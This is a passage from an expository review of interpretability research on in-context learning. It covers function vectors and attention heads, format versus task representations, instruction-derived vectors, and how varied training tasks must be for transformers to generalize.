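Ablation shows that a model needs certain heads. To find out whether their outputs are enough to produce the task, researchers add them to a run that has no demonstrations. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, did this with about 40 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. For opposites, the procedure is:

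1. Run the model on many prompts such as "hot: cold, big: small, wet:", and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts with the answers shuffled, so that the pairs no longer show the task.
3. In these shuffled runs, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
4. Choose the heads with the largest effect over all tasks (ten in GPT-J) and add up their averages for opposites. The sum is the function vector.
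5. Add this vector to the hidden state of the last token in a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

The vector should make the model more likely to answer "short" when the prompt contains only a word such as "tall". Across six tasks, it raised zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. These figures include only items that the model gets right with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can bring out.

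The vectors contain more than a list of likely answers. Todd and colleagues found that they often encode the words a task can produce, but a vector rebuilt from those words alone doesn't work as well. The original vectors also work in other layouts. In 20 templates with different prefixes and separators, they raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. In ordinary sentences beginning 'The word "x" means', the vector for opposites raised accuracy from 1.5% to 55.2%.

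Yang and colleagues built separate vectors from the recognition heads and the learning heads. For classification, the recognition vectors raised zero-shot accuracy to about the level reached with demonstrations, while the learning vectors raised it much less. Yang and colleagues conclude that zero-shot prompting fails mainly because the model doesn't recognise the label set. This fits the unreadable answers of LLaMA-2 7B, but a prompt such as "I like this movie. Sentiment:" doesn't list the permitted labels. Adding a sentence that names them might produce much of the same improvement, as it did for ChatGPT in Long and colleagues' experiment. In the two Qwen models, which already did better zero-shot, both kinds of vector worked equally well.

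Averaging also put the learning vectors at a disadvantage. Each vector is an average over 50 prompts with different correct answers. If half the answers are "positive" and half are "negative", the pushes towards each label largely cancel out, and the average can't contain the right answer for a new review. A recognition vector doesn't have this problem, because the label set is the same in every prompt.

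The learning vectors did better than recognition vectors and vectors from random heads in open-ended writing. Yang and colleagues asked for short positive or negative film reviews, had a GPT model rate them from 0 to 10, and found the same pattern with book reviews. They suggest that a task without a fixed list of answers depends less on recognising labels and more on learning how inputs relate to outputs.

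That is plausible, but the comparison is somewhat biased against recognition. To find recognition heads for this task, the researchers looked for heads that promote the words "positive" and "negative", which a review should not contain. Heads that promote the style or length of a review would have matched the format better. If the prompts used to create the film-review vector were evenly mixed between positive and negative, the vector could not have carried the sentiment that a particular prompt asked for. It more likely helped the model write something that read like a film review, which is partly a matter of format.

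### The same task in two formats

A more direct test of format is to take the vector from one format and use it in another. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave four models seven word tasks in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. Function vectors for the same task were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different tasks in the same type of format had an average similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction.

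The format also showed up in what the vectors did. In one test, the prompt mixed English opposites with French translations and ended with "salty", which the model was about to translate into French. These are the words whose probability rose most after the researchers added a vector for opposites:

| Where the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
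| Open questions in French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The bracket comes from the multiple-choice layout, where every answer is a letter in brackets. For the concept vectors in the last column, Opiełka and colleagues chose heads whose outputs were similar for the same task in every format. Hardly any of these heads were also used in the function vectors.

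So the models represent some tasks independently of format, but these representations aren't the main cause of few-shot answers. Concept vectors had almost no effect on answers to a zero-shot prompt. They helped only when the prompt already contained the task, as the mixed prompt did.

However, the heads that make up function vectors can still help across formats. Opiełka and colleagues moved head outputs from prompts in one format into shuffled prompts in another. From multiple choice to open English questions, the best single head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average, compared with only 0.02 in the opposite direction. The shuffled prompt still showed the target format, so the moved output had to supply only the task. This test is close to the "different format, same task" row of the crossed design, and some of the task carries over, but much more easily in one direction.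 Multiple choice may be harder to repair with a single head because the model must also find the letter that goes with its answer.

### Instructions and demonstrations

If demonstrations only identify a task, an instruction that names the task might produce the same internal state. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared demonstrations with instructions on 50 datasets. To test instructions, they used Todd and colleagues' method but replaced the demonstrations with short instructions, such as "Map country names to their capitals", and the shuffled prompts with unrelated text or instructions for other tasks.

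Vectors from instructions also raised zero-shot accuracy, from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, but they came mostly from different attention heads than the vectors from demonstrations. Of the 20 heads used for each kind of vector, the two kinds shared seven in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding either one. Davidson and colleagues take this as evidence that the two contain different information. For some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from making a larger change to the model's activations.

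Davidson and colleagues dropped a few classification datasets because a model needs to know the answer format to get the questions right, and short instructions don't necessarily provide it. These datasets would have been the most informative about format, and the difference between the two kinds of vector might have been larger on them.

Later work found more in common between instructions and demonstrations. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, translated the output of each head into the vocabulary words it most resembles. For some heads these words describe the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" when the model is looking for an opposite. Across 17 tasks, instructions and demonstrations shared an average of 73% of these heads. The test was lenient, since a head counted if just one of its top ten words matched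 the task in as few as a tenth of the prompts. But the heads do affect the answers, because activating them in prompts without task information recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

These heads became more active with more demonstrations, as expected if each one adds evidence about the task. Ambiguous demonstrations weakened them. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and the Hwasong-6 missile with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. The intended answer was its maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America", because North Korea could be read as either the missile's maker or its country. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports that the heads behind function vectors give more weight to demonstrations that clearly reveal the task.

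The two studies of instructions are compatible if a model uses several mechanisms to reach the same answer. One group of attention heads can encode roughly what the task is whether the prompt gives examples or instructions, while other heads depend on which of the two it gives. Both studies used mostly simple tasks that take a few words to describe.

### One vector for 3,096 tasks

Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested a much wider range of tasks. They took instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, and had two Qwen models write at least 30 input-output pairs for each of 3,096 tasks, from classifying topics to rewriting sentences. Their task vector is simpler than a function vector. It is the whole hidden state from one layer of Llama 3 8B, taken at the arrow between the last input and its missing output. They used it to replace the hidden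 state at the same point in a zero-shot prompt, and layer 15 worked best.

A language model scored every output from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness. With a task vector, the format scores were consistently higher than the correctness scores. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the tested model may have learned that it should choose a class but not what each class meant. The scores don't prove this, because the judge gave any class label a high format score, even a wrong one, and producing some label is easier than producing the right one. But they are consistent with the other evidence that the form of an answer is easier to convey.

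The vector alone got the model to translate a sentence into French and to classify "World Cup football results" as sports, but not to sort "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type. With demonstrations, the model wrote "Banana: Fruit" and so on, but with the vector it only repeated the three words in various orders.

The failures led to a test with structured output, much like the extraction tasks. The model read an advertisement for a car and had to write its colour, city and model as JSON, always in that order. Tikhonov and colleagues compared one vector, inserted before the answer began, with separate vectors inserted at each step. They took the separate vectors from the matching positions in a demonstration about a different car. These are the average probabilities of the right token over 100 advertisements:

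| Token to write | No vector | One vector | A vector for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector made almost no difference. The vector taken just before "green" in the demonstration made the model write "red" for a red car, so it must have conveyed that a colour comes next but not which one. Field names are part of the format and values are part of the content, and the model needed a new internal state for each.

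The comparison is somewhat biased towards the separate vectors, because the researchers supplied the order of the fields by choosing the matching position at every step. All the results also come from one model. Still, they make it unlikely that a model stores everything it takes from demonstrations at one point in the prompt. Most of these studies measure only the first token of an answer, so they miss whatever the model takes from the demonstrations after that.

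### How varied the training tasks must be

Pretrained models can already do most of the tasks in these studies. Whether demonstrations can also teach a model a new task may depend on its training data, which outsiders can't control or fully inspect for a large language model. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small transformers from scratch on problems with numbers.

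Each task is a hidden list of ten weights, w. An input x is a list of ten random numbers, and the output is

y = w · x + noise,

where w · x multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. The network sees up to 50 examples from the same task and has to predict the output for the last input. To do this for a new task, it must work out the weights from the examples.

Each list of weights is a vector of length 1, so it is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. Goddard and colleagues chose one point as the centre and trained each network only on tasks within a certain angle of it. The training tasks are all very similar when that angle is 15 degrees and cover the whole sphere when it is 180 degrees. The researchers then tested every network on tasks from all over the sphere.

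Networks trained on tasks covering less than about 120 degrees of the sphere did well inside that range but had only some partial success outside it. Networks trained on a wider range did about equally well everywhere, including on the far side of the sphere, where they had seen no tasks. The threshold was about 135 degrees when the outputs were noisy, but it stayed near 120 degrees with two, three or ten layers and with different numbers of dimensions.

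In ten dimensions, an angle of 120 degrees covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, so the networks had to generalize to only the remaining 6%. In three dimensions the same angle covers 75%, yet the change came at about the same point. The proportion of possible tasks seen in training therefore doesn't seem to determine when the change happens. The remaining tasks were also truly different from the training tasks, since those at the far pole are 60 degrees from the nearest one.

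The number of training tasks also mattered. Goddard and colleagues trained networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Networks trained on too few tasks memorised them and failed on new ones, even inside the training range. Networks trained on many similar tasks handled new tasks inside the range but not outside it. Only networks trained on many tasks spread over a wide range succeeded both inside and outside it.

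This suggests another explanation for why Xie and colleagues' small networks failed on new concepts. The five concepts in their training may have been too few or too similar for a more general method to develop. A perfect Bayesian learner whose prior covered only the training range would also fail outside it, because it would always choose weights from inside. Networks whose training range extended to 45 degrees or more did better than such a learner would on the far side of the sphere. But with few examples in the prompt, networks trained on a narrow range beat ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting such weights, on tasks within that range.

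These experiments show that a transformer can learn a method from its training tasks that also works on tasks unlike any of them. They can't show how varied pretraining must be for a language model to do the same, because nobody knows how to measure the angle between two language tasks, such as summarising a chat and writing a database query. The result also depends on what changes between training and testing. Goddard and colleagues cite other experiments in which transformers failed when the relation between inputs and outputs changed, or when the test weights were at right angles to all those in training.

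The networks also had no format to learn, because every task laid out its numbers in the same way. The examples in each prompt always followed the same rule as the test item. The experiment therefore tested new tasks with suitable examples, whereas a cross-dataset test often has a familiar task with unsuitable ones. To imitate a cross-dataset test more closely, an experiment could generate the examples from one list of weights and the test item from a slightly different list, then measure how quickly the predictions get worse as the difference between the lists grows.
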